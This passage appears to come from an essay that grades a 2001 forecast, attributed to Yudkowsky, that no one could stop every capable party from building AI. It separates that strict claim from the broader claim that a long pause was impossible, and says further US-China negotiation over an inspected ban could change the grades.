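In its strict form, the forecast is acceptable as a judgement about what humanity could achieve. A careful person in 2001 could reasonably have given at least a 95 per cent chance that people would be unable to stop every capable party from ever building AI. The precedents supported that figure, but they did not justify calling it "impossible" to stop them all. Nothing since then has given a strong reason to change the figure.

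The same confidence was not justified for the claim that a pause of ten or thirty years was impossible. Yudkowsky did not quite make this claim, but his advice against campaigning depended on something like it. The record of 2001 did not rule out a long pause among the few countries able to build advanced AI, nor have the attempts since 2023. The broader claim is unproven, and people repeated it with too much confidence.

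These grades are provisional because claim 1 has no end date. If the United States and China negotiated seriously for years and failed to agree on a ban with inspections, the broader reading would look more plausible. If they agreed on one and it held for a decade, the broader reading would be wrong, and even the strict form would look less secure.
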